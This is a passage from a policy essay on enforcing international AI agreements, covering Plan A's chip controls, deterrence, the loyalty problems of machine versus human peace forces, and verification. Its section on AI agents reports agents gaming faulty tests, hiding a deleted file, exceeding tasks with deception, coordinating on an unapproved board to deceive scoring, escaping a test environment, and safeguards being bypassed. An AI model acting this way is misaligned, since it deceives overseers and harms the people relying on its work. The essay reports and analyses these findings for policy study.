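Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a listed co-author, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the deal is supposed to be "trustless", meaning it should work even if both sides try their hardest to cheat. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace nearly all existing ones, and move them to data centres that both could audit. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch the most capable models and report suspicious behaviour to people.

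Companies would also have to publish their algorithms and the activity of their research data centres. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, explained why in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded that July. A company could mislead a few government auditors, or wait until they had left, but it would find it much harder to fool every competitor, academic and foreign government reading the same logs. Each government would regulate its own companies and bargain with the others about what to forbid, without a global regulator.

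The number of chips would keep growing during the slowdown, partly so that companies could use safer but less efficient ways of building AI. This growth would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033, and 100 times as much again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal might take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

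The planners' answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". New American chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from China, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. In case someone got around the codes, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the other's nearby data centres, and the owners would presumably wreck their chips before losing them. Both sides would then have roughly the computing power they had before the deal. Kokotajlo wants this to be "an off-ramp from World War III rather than an on-ramp", with China able to disable the new American chips without firing missiles at Virginia.

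The consultants of 1946 also wanted to spread dangerous plants among the nations, but they wanted each nation to have something to rely on if the arrangement failed. Plan A, by contrast, deliberately puts each country's plants where that country cannot defend them.

### Multi-sovereign deterrence

A proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence would add an international organisation but deny it final authority. The organisation would hold most of the world's advanced computing power at a few remote sites and supervise all frontier AI research there. It would be modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, whose executive could act quickly but answered to a council of governments and to a parliament that could dismiss it. The organisation would punish minor violations by denying a member the best AI models, and the most serious ones by reducing that member's access to computing power.

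Member states would have their own means of enforcement. Perhaps 30 per cent of them, acting together, could switch off chips anywhere in the system. In an extreme case, any state with suitable missiles could destroy a site, which is one reason to build the sites far from cities. Governments could therefore stop the organisation without its permission if a faction captured it, which they could not do with a captured guardian.

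The 30 per cent rule, like the automatic return of sanctions on Iran, would stop any single great power from blocking a punishment. But a minority could also switch off chips for bad reasons, such as gaining an advantage in an unrelated dispute. The rule gives small states some influence, but only the strongest states could use missiles if the switches failed.

### Whether anyone would destroy the chips

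Forethought says that for Plan A's threat to work, the victim would have to detect the violation within days or even hours, destroy the chips before the cheat could send troops to defend them, and be willing to carry out the threat. Forethought worries most about whether the victim would be willing.

Nuclear deterrence works because Russia knows that if it fires at the United States, the United States will fire back. The same threat of retaliation protects a state that cheats when the targets are data centres. If the United States cheated, China would hesitate to destroy American data centres because the United States would then destroy China's. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy, because the United States could otherwise rebuild quickly.

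Punishing a violation would especially hurt the weaker country. In the scenario, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20 per cent. The United States has 80 per cent of the reserves that would survive a breakdown, and China has 8 per cent. If China punished an American violation, it would go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth as much.

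In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo agreed that the costs of destroying chips would be huge, and said they should be, because otherwise governments would threaten to do it in disputes over tariffs. He also accepted that the threat might fail. A new American president, encouraged by real progress on alignment, might go ahead with superintelligence while other governments were too afraid of the economic damage to stop it. Kokotajlo thinks this would still be better than no deal, because the other governments would hold back only if they thought things would probably turn out well.

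That is too generous to the other governments, which might also hold back because their cabinets were divided or because leaders often prefer a possible disaster later to a certain one today. With an intelligence explosion under way, they might have only a few days to decide.

One alternative is to stop building chips during the slowdown and let AI improve through better software. Forethought leans towards starting this way because it would leave less computing power for a sudden race. Kokotajlo calls it a reasonable alternative but points out that algorithms can't be uninvented once they are discovered.

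Forethought also suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also bring back an AI guardian with a very narrow mandate. Plan A eventually leads to something similar, so it leaves force to people only temporarily. According to Alexander, once governments were very sure that their AI systems were aligned, perhaps around 2040, they would give those systems the final say over nuclear weapons, so that an AI could refuse a launch order given for no reason.

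### Disputes without a judge

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) criticizes the plan for describing in detail how the United States and China could ruin each other while saying almost nothing about how they would try to settle a dispute first. It asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think the research is safe, but American regulators want it banned. The American president telephones Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too.

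Most agreements limit what the parties can fight about. The World Trade Organization's dispute procedure, for example, is supposed to produce results that differ from those the stronger party could force. The critic doubts that Plan A lacks a dispute procedure by accident, because one that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing. With only two members, nobody could break a tie, and neither would want to let a third country do it.

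One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better idea, but that even without a procedure, open research and the threat to the chips would greatly improve on the present situation. The critic answered that governments might never sign, because they would be exchanging a vague danger from AI for the definite risk of letting their greatest rival cripple their economy. The critic also said that China might depend less on AI chips than the United States did, and destroy everyone's chips to gain an advantage. Nuclear deterrence also has a clear signal, because radar can detect missiles in flight, whereas experts would probably disagree about whether a dangerous AI project was under way.

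The author's reply is about how the deal would operate, while the critic's answer is mostly about how anyone would set it up. Both may be right. Two governments would probably handle a crisis better if they could see each other's research, but they might refuse to join without knowing who would settle their disputes. Commercial treaties often let each side choose one arbitrator and have those two choose a third. That might work for a dispute about an inspector's access to a building. It is harder to imagine either superpower letting an arbitrator decide whether its rival's research threatened its own survival.

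### How much the inspectors would see

The critic's other main objection is to surveillance. Inspectors would tap the optical cables in data centres and could read what passed through them. The plan forecasts that almost all work will involve AI, so a government with access to the taps could read nearly everyone's business plans, designs and political strategies. The plan allows some services to keep no record of their users' conversations, but full protection would cover computing power equal to only 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. Services without it could use a million times as much. The critic adds that governments could drop the privacy rules without affecting the rest of the deal, and that nothing in the plan would stop them.

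The plan's author replied that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a complete halt to AI development, and that Plan A would at least spread advanced AI among more companies and countries and let the public see how companies train it. The author also offered concessions, saying the plan would still work if it allowed much more private computing and dropped its ban on new open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines.

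In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), Alexander compares the proposed rules to American controls on addictive medicines, which burden factories and pharmacies but don't affect most people. He accepts that banning new open-weight models would be a real loss of freedom. He points out that OpenAI already reviews some users' conversations and considers reporting them to the police.

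Alexander's comparison works well for the rules on factories but less well for the taps, because a tap could show what people were thinking about, while a pharmacy's records show who bought a drug. The concessions matter more, because they suggest that the surveillance is not essential to the deal. But governments would decide whether to make them, and a government that wanted to watch its citizens could use the treaty as an excuse.

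### Why a government would stay in the agreement

Friedman's more basic objection, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is that monitoring can detect when a government breaks a rule but cannot give any government a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. Even perfect inspection would not help if no terms suited both sides. Plan A appeals to China because it would open up American algorithms and give Chinese companies time to catch up, which are the terms Washington would be most reluctant to accept. If the deal preserved the American lead instead, Beijing would see it as containment.

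Friedman also doubts that any inspection system could work without trust. Each government would have to trust the monitoring equipment, the other's declaration of how many chips it started with, and the inspectors, who might be spying. Putting data centres where a rival could destroy them might also make a crisis worse. Unlike a nuclear submarine, a data centre in Mongolia could not survive a surprise attack and retaliate later, so each side would be tempted to act first in a false alarm.

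History gives this objection considerable support. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, while international inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. Tensions over Ukraine led Russia in 2023 to suspend New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. New START and the treaty before it had helped limit the two arsenals for many years without a world enforcer. But both countries had kept enough weapons to destroy each other, so neither could gain much by hiding a few more warheads, whereas a country might gain far more by hiding a superintelligence.

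Katzke and Futerman could answer that the danger of the race is itself a reason to stay in the deal. That holds as long as leaders believe in the danger. In the terms of the two tables, a president who thinks engineers have solved alignment may value racing alone at 12 where the previous president valued it at 2, and no inspector could change that. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a Plan A co-author, cites an estimate of about 50 per cent for the chance that such a deal would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. It puts the risk from a secret project that overtakes the deal, or looks set to, at only about 20 per cent, and this smaller risk is the one that better inspectors would reduce.

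Friedman would begin with much smaller steps: advance notice of some activities, limited visits to civilian data centres, crisis hotlines, and concessions that either side could reverse. Governments could accept these steps without first agreeing on the future balance of power. But they might not slow AI development enough to prevent the danger the larger plans are meant to address.

### When the violator is a great power

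Leaving force to states avoids several obstacles that defeated earlier plans. Governments would keep their armies and alliances and could leave, so they would give up less sovereignty than under a guardian. But they would have to admit foreign auditors and, under Plan A, put some of their most valuable industry within a rival's reach. The world body would not need loyal soldiers, because each government would use its own, and withholding a code requires none. The danger of world tyranny would also be smaller, though the United States and China could still dictate terms to everyone else.

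Verification would matter more in this design than in any other, because there would be no guardian to protect a country whose rival had secretly cheated. The country would have only its own forces and whatever warning the inspectors gave it.

If inspectors found a forbidden data centre in a small country, the United States and China could cut off its supply of chips, impose sanctions and finally destroy the building, and the country could do little about it. If the data centre were in the United States or China, the veto by force would return, because the violator could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. It could also answer the loss of its chips by disabling its rival's, so it might escape punishment without using weapons. Plan A would not require a Security Council vote, but the violator would not need a legal veto if everyone else was afraid to act.

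The commitment problem also returns. Governments would have promised to punish a violation despite great harm to themselves, and when the time came they would have strong reason to look for an excuse not to. Acheson and Lippmann saw the same difficulty in the Baruch Plan. AI inspectors could give governments earlier warning and better evidence, and the off-switches would let them try something else before firing missiles, but governments would still have to decide whether to act.

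## Whether machines solve the problem of soldiers' loyalty

A government that has promised to punish a violator or to supply troops to a world authority may change its mind when the time comes, and the soldiers themselves may refuse to fight. Hans Morgenthau's *The Political Conditions for an International Police Force* (1963) sets two tests for any police force. It must be reliable, meaning loyal to the political authorities above it and in agreement with them about law and justice. It must also be effective, meaning strong enough compared with the people likely to break the law. Reliability is necessary for effectiveness but does not guarantee it. An AI enforcer looks most promising on reliability, since a machine has no country to be loyal to.

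*The Political Conditions for an International Police Force* draws on histories of the Holy Roman Empire and of Frederick the Great of Prussia, who in 1757 defeated something like an international police force. Frederick had invaded Saxony, a fellow member of the Empire, and the Empire's assembly raised an army from its other members to punish him. At Rossbach he routed this army and its French allies in about an hour and a half, although they outnumbered him nearly two to one. Some of the Empire's contingents came from states that sympathised with him, but disloyalty was only part of the problem, because many contingents were also badly trained.

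### Dicks and the international soldier

In *National Loyalty, Identity, and the International Soldier* (1963), the British psychiatrist Henry Dicks tried to imagine the conflicts that soldiers in a future peace force would feel, and reviewed ways to ease or prevent them. He started from the principle that a group can pursue its aim effectively only if its members are reasonably free from crises of loyalty. A French soldier sent to disarm France would face such a crisis, but a Brazilian soldier might not, unless Brazil's government took France's side.

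The American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed one remedy in 1958. Their UN force would recruit volunteers individually, with no more than 3 per cent from any one country. Governments could not recall the soldiers because they had not sent them, and few soldiers would ever face their own compatriots. Training might also make them loyal to the force itself.

Later research suggests that training has limits. Michigan State University's *Prof. Brathwaite explores nationalism's role in combat motivation* (2025) describes a study of the British imperial army in the Second World War, which the British organised by national groups. Brathwaite argues that soldiers' commitment depends partly on whether a war's aims fit their beliefs about their nation, and that nationalism can weaken motivation when the two conflict. In *Soldiers' Dilemma* (2022), Joyce ran a survey experiment in Liberia's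 army, which American trainers had taught to respect human rights and obey civilian authorities. When those two principles conflicted, the soldiers put loyalty to their unit, the military and their shared goals first. The effect was strongest among soldiers with the most American training.

So training may well create a new loyalty, but perhaps to the world army itself rather than to the council. Such soldiers might ignore a call from their home countries and still put the army's interests ahead of the council's orders.

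### Governments that withheld their troops

In practice, the United Nations has had more trouble with governments than with soldiers' consciences. The Charter's drafters expected the great powers to supply its forces under Article 43 agreements, but nobody signed any. Lincoln Bloomfield (1963), in his *Foreword* to the symposium that included Morgenthau and Dicks, noted that smaller countries supplied the troops instead, and that these troops were the best obtainable in the circumstances.

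Governments lent troops to the UN on conditions. In the Congo, several governments that supported the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, thought the UN force had failed him when his rivals removed and arrested him. Indonesia, Morocco and others withdrew their troops in the following months, and the force shrank from about 20,000 to fewer than 15,000 until India sent a brigade. France and the Soviet Union refused to pay their share of the costs. Bloomfield wrote that the operation brought the UN "to the verge of bankruptcy".

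In April 1994 Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers at the start of a genocide that killed at least half a million people. Belgium withdrew its contingent, and the Security Council voted to cut the UN force from about 2,500 to 270. On 17 May the Council authorised 5,500, but in late July the force had about 550 soldiers. Nineteen governments had told the UN that they were keeping a total of 31,000 troops on standby for such missions. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the Secretary-General, said that he asked them all and they all refused.

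Recent attempts have gone little better. In 2023 the Council authorised a Kenyan-led mission to help Haiti's police fight the gangs that controlled most of the capital. Its planners wanted 2,500 people, but only about 1,000 had arrived by September 2025, when the Council voted to replace the mission with a force of up to 5,500.

The Council authorised an International Stabilization Force for Gaza in November 2025. Its American commander said the following February that he planned for 20,000 soldiers, and Indonesia offered up to 8,000. By November 2026, six countries had said they were willing to take part, according to *Israel approves deployment of first 250 foreign troops in Gaza* (Cregor, 2026). Only Morocco, Kosovo and Albania had signed agreements by 3 December, and the first 500 troops were due in early 2027, according to *Gaza stabilization force to deploy 500 troops in 60 days, commander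 says* (Xinhua, 2026).

| Force | Planned or authorised strength | What governments supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Congo, 1960–61 | About 20,000 | Nearly all of it, then fewer than 15,000 after the withdrawals |
| Rwanda, 1994 | 5,500 from 17 May | About 550 by late July |
| Haiti, 2023–25 | 2,500 | About 1,000 |
| Gaza, 2025–26 | 20,000 | None by early December 2026, with up to 500 expected within 60 days |

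These shortfalls had different causes. In Rwanda, governments mostly did not want their soldiers to die in a country that mattered little to them. In Gaza, they also disagreed about what the soldiers were for. The Council had given the force a broad mandate, including protecting civilians and training Palestinian police. *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says* (Cornwell, 2026) reports that Israel approved only a limited pilot in an area its own army controls, and that its Foreign Ministry called disarming Hamas the force's sole mission. The Jerusalem Post's *Indonesia awaits clarity on Israel deal for Gaza multinational force* reports that Indonesia prepared its troops while waiting to learn what Israel had agreed to.

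### What machines would change

A machine force would remove governments' reluctance to risk their soldiers' lives. Belgium would have had much less reason to leave Rwanda if it had lost ten robots instead of ten soldiers. In May 1994, the Security Council could have sent 5,500 machines from a depot without asking nineteen governments for soldiers, and the machines could have reached Kigali within days.

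The machines would probably not have been deployed in April, however. That month the Council voted to shrink the force, and the United States had argued for withdrawing it altogether. Some of the Council's reluctance came from fear of casualties, particularly after eighteen American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, and machines would have reduced that fear. But its members also did not want to pay for another intervention or become responsible for its outcome, so the Council could have decided to do nothing even with obedient machines.

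Machines would help least in Gaza. Indonesian voters would worry less about sending robots than about sending soldiers with families at home. But Israel, Hamas and the governments paying for the robots would still disagree about whether to disarm Hamas or protect civilians, and Israel would still control whether the robots could enter Gaza.

Machines also have no home country, so they would not need Clark and Sohn's 3 per cent rule. But their builder, their suppliers and the people able to retrain them are all based in particular countries. In 1947 France and China wanted the right to reclaim their troops, and countries could easily gain a similar power over a machine force. A country that made the force's chips could refuse to send replacements, and a country that hosted its data centres could switch them off.

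Suppliers can already interfere with a military's use of machines that follow its orders. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to use it to guide sea drones against the Russian fleet. The drones could not reach their targets without the company's permission to use the service there.

Retraining is a more serious weakness than supply. As in the coups that Davidson and colleagues warn about, a plotter would not need to win over many officers, because somebody with access to a model's training could change the behaviour of every machine in the force with one update. The authority would have to worry much more about the loyalty of a few engineers, though less about that of thousands of soldiers.

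Founders could divide control over updates. For example, the machines might accept new software only if three of five governments had signed it cryptographically. No government could then rewrite the force's loyalties alone, but any three that wanted to shelter an aggressor could block the repair of a fault. The founders could also store several years of spare parts, so that a supplier could not disable the force during a crisis. Software is harder to stockpile because opponents would keep finding new ways to deceive it.

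All this assumes that training makes the machines behave as intended. Morgenthau thought a reliable force had to share its authority's ideas of law and justice as well as obey its orders. Soldiers need to share those ideas because orders can't cover every situation. An AI enforcer would too, so its reliability depends on alignment.

### Whether current AI agents follow the rules

Nobody has published a test of an AI enforcer. The closest evidence is about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, mostly in offices and software companies. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether agents learn to break rules from one another. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 agents received programming problems. In the standard version, one of the tests of the code was wrong, so honest code always failed it. Vaid instructed the agents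 not to write code that merely produced the faulty test's required answer, and to stop and explain if they could not finish.

Only 7 per cent of agents broke the rule when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of their work, 4 per cent broke it after seeing only honest work, but 94 per cent did after seeing that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheat, the share of cheats grew from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but to only 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings.

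An enforcer made of many machines that read one another's reports could have the same weakness. Suppose one unit fires on a truck it had no right to attack, and headquarters records the mission as a success. Other units might conclude from the record that such attacks are allowed. Human soldiers also learn from what their officers tolerate, but a bad example spreads more slowly through an army than through a shared database.

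The result did not hold in every case. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. On a second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Most of Vaid's experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

Agents can also fail as a group without breaking any rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, they had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below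 $1,000. They could not do both, so they had to choose between safety and money.

Programs built by teams of agents running on Anthropic's Mythos Preview caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than programs built by single agents. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's teams scored only 3 points lower on safety. Neither a single agent's good behaviour nor a team's results on another task was therefore a good guide to how a team would behave.

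Srinivasan and colleagues traced most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, or fix it when they did notice. Reviewing one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

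In the version of the night watchman that divides deciding, checking and acting among three systems, each may assume that another has checked whether the building is still a barracks. Srinivasan and colleagues' results suggest giving one system responsibility for the whole operation, but that would bring back some of the concentrated power that the founders had tried to avoid.

### How far office and software tests apply to armed force

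How often AI agents cheat depends heavily on the model. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It reports how often agents from 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures of 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide, and Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself.

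Even the lowest of these rates would be too high for an armed force, because a soldier who wrongly destroyed a single bridge might start a war. If an agent had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of cheating on each task, it would have about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. This is only an illustration, since the scenarios are not a random sample of military orders. In one of them, an agent asked to free some storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

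There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to an enforcer. Its builders would train and test it for its own work, probably for years, and would choose the most reliable model they could find. The wide gap between the best and worst models suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating. In Vaid's experiments, an agent could pass the faulty test only by cheating, and founders could avoid rewarding an enforcer for results it could achieve only by breaking the rules.

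But armed enforcement is also harder than programming in some ways. Nobody can rerun an attack, as a programmer reruns code, to find out whether the target was preparing for war. The people being policed would also try to deceive the enforcer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that more capable models may find unforeseen ways to cheat, or try harder to hide them. AISI has tested models on breaking into simulated computer systems, which is closer to military work than office tasks. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in one set of tests tried to get around the rules.

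Agents have also misbehaved outside controlled experiments. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of these, the agents both exceeded their task and used some form of deception. Faisal describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board about ways to deceive the scoring system. Agents in the test also escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents probably found such a message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they corrupted one another.

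Most of these agents were trying too hard to complete their tasks, and none was serving a foreign government. National contingents usually failed the United Nations by doing too little, whereas an AI enforcer might fail by using a weapon its mandate forbids to stop an invasion. Its builders would have to guard against a different kind of unreliability than the one that worried Dicks.

### Maven and the war with Iran

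The American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026 is a better guide to AI in combat than any office test, although people remained in command. In November 2026, Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported that Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

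The cause of that strike is disputed. Press reports citing American officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

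None of these explanations involves disloyalty, since every part of the system was working for the government that owned it. If the officials are right, the school was hit because nobody corrected an old record in time, much as the agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams left problems to one another. Obedience does not prevent that kind of mistake, and may make it worse if an operator trusts the machine too much to question it.

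If a machine force under a council struck a thousand targets in a day, it would hit one every 86 seconds on average. The ambassadors on the council could not debate each target, so they would have to approve a campaign and leave the choice of targets to officers and machines. They would have much less control over how the force fought than over whether it fought.

### Soldiers who refuse to fire

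Unreliable soldiers have sometimes protected people from their own governments. In Manila in 1986, troops refused to attack the crowds around two rebel commanders, and President Marcos fled. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Non-violent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. They argue that this is partly because soldiers and police are more likely to change sides when the people in front of them are unarmed.

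A soldier's refusal does not always stop a crackdown. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the government sent other units, which killed hundreds of people or more. In Bahrain in 2011, the monarchy's security forces stayed loyal. They included many recruits from Pakistan, Jordan and other countries, who had few ties to the protesters. Rulers have often hired foreigners because they were more willing to shoot, which counts against the view of an AI enforcer's supporters that its lack of a home country guarantees fairness.

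Joyce found in Liberia that many soldiers put their unit before human rights, which is another reason not to idealise human soldiers. An AI system would not fear a court martial or want revenge for a dead friend, and training might make it refuse unlawful orders more consistently than human soldiers do.

Some AI agents already object to what other agents do. In a 2026 Google DeepMind study, 100 agents worked on mathematical proofs and one found a way to get false proofs accepted. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how the trick spread through a shared library. According to tbreak, a technology news site, about 24 per cent of the agents acted as whistleblowers, checking false proofs, warning others and filing complaints. They could not stop the cheating because nobody had given them the means.

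A machine's ability to refuse orders would still be a weaker check on a ruler than a soldier's. A ruler cannot be sure that a whole army will obey, because soldiers decide separately. Copies of one AI model would tend to decide alike, so if its builders had forgotten to forbid something, every copy might do it when ordered to.

A ruler also cannot rehearse a massacre with real soldiers, because word would get out and some of them might turn on him. With a private copy of an AI enforcer, he could try thousands of versions of the same order until it accepted one. The Frontier Hazard Tracker records 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people to get around the safeguards of 26 models, and 2.8 per cent of the attempts succeeded. Keeping copies of an enforcer away from every government would therefore be as important as training it to refuse.

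Founders could let people keep the power to refuse by requiring officers from several countries to authorise each use of force. This would slow the enforcer down and again let governments obstruct it, by pressing their own officers to withhold approval. Officers who could block abuses could also block legitimate uses of force, so the founders would have to decide how much unreliability to accept.

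### The verdict for each form of enforcer

An unarmed AI inspector barely needs soldiers' loyalty, since it cannot hurt anyone. It would need far fewer people than the inspectorate that the consultants of 1946 rejected, so there would be fewer inspectors whom governments could order to ignore violations. Enforcement would still depend on national armies, so the inspector would not solve the problem of unwilling troops.

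Once operating, a machine force under a council would largely solve the problem of soldiers' loyalty, at least against an offender that did not make the machines' chips or control their software. Governments would no longer have to send their own people, and a mission like the one in Rwanda would not wait months for soldiers. The council could still fail to order the force to act. A machine force would probably be harder to found than a human one, because governments that once insisted on a right to recall their troops would want similar rights over the machines, and few countries could build machines to contribute.

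With the guardian, there would be no troops to be recalled or to hesitate, so it offers the largest gain if its builders succeed. It also needs the most reliable AI, because no officer could refuse a bad order or notice an old school on a target list. The best current agents follow the rules in most tests. That is encouraging for an assistant, but the world's only army should have to be far more reliable.

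## Whether AI closes the gaps in verification

An enforcer that followed its mandate perfectly could still attack an innocent country if its information was wrong. The earlier plans had three gaps in verification. Inspectors could not count on finding hidden weapons. Governments could not let them search freely without exposing secrets. And a government that discovered a violation often could not prove it to the others whose help it needed. AI would narrow these gaps by different amounts, but governments would also have to inspect the AI.

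### The gaps during the Cold War

In proposals to a UN disarmament subcommittee in London on 10 May 1955, the Soviet government admitted that even under a formal agreement, a state could evade international control and secretly build up atomic and hydrogen weapons. Both superpowers had been producing bomb material for years, and either could have set some aside before any inspectors arrived. The Soviet government proposed posting observers at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, where they could at least see an army gathering for a surprise attack.

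Honest governments lose track of nuclear material too. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published a history of American plutonium. The department's records showed 2.8 tonnes more than it could find, about 2.5 per cent of all the plutonium the country had ever acquired. Much of the difference probably came from poor measurements and from plutonium left in pipes and waste. But the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb, and by that measure 2.8 tonnes is enough for 350 bombs.

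The superpowers argued about secrecy for even longer. In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that each country let the other's aircraft photograph its territory, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected this as spying. From 1958 they negotiated over a ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. They first asked for about twenty visits a year, but by early 1963 they were asking for seven. Khrushchev would accept only two or three, because he thought the inspectors would be spies. The treaty the superpowers signed that August did not ban underground tests.

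Proof was a separate difficulty, because governments could not easily check the evidence behind another government's accusations. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American Secretary of State, showed the Security Council satellite photographs and played intercepted conversations as evidence that Iraq was hiding forbidden weapons. Most of the Council was not persuaded, and after the invasion nobody found the stockpiles he had described.

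### Finding what a state has hidden

AI should help most with searches that involve too many records for people to read. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China despite American export controls. The routes included purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and a $4.6 billion importer already under American scrutiny. An AI inspector could run the same kind of search every day on the records of every port and company it had access to.

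Most of the detailed work on AI inspection concerns these chips. They are easier to track than most weapons because only a few factories can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking the chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because developers may learn to train one AI system across many small sites.

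*AI 2040* estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*. Most chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Customer records from companies such as Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC would lead to most of the others. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo says that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare.

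Tracing 98.5 per cent of chips would not be enough to enforce the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which allows at most 10²⁴ operations for training one AI system. If the world had 20 million AI chips, 300,000 would stay hidden. If those were all Nvidia H100s, linked together and running at 40 per cent of their top speed, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than two and a half hours. The treaty's members would therefore have to rely on spies and whistleblowers to find the hidden chips.

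Plan A could tolerate more hidden chips, because the open projects would have far more computing power than a secret one. The planners consider a secret project with the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, when the world has about 200 million. Alexander reports their calculation that a government using the hidden 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage. But this calculation depends on how much the secret project can learn from everyone else's research, which Plan A would publish. The planners try to limit what it can learn by having companies improve AI mostly with more chips and less with better algorithms. Chips and algorithms will still improve, and Alexander accepts that such a deal becomes impossible once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI.

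Chip smuggling offers some evidence on whether 98.5 per cent is realistic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about 3 per cent of the world's stock, twice the share that the planners expect to stay hidden. The comparison is a little unfair to the planners, because the smugglers were evading only the United States, and under Plan A the Chinese government would have promised to declare the chips. But a government that meant to cheat would start with chips that no supplier had recorded as being in its country.

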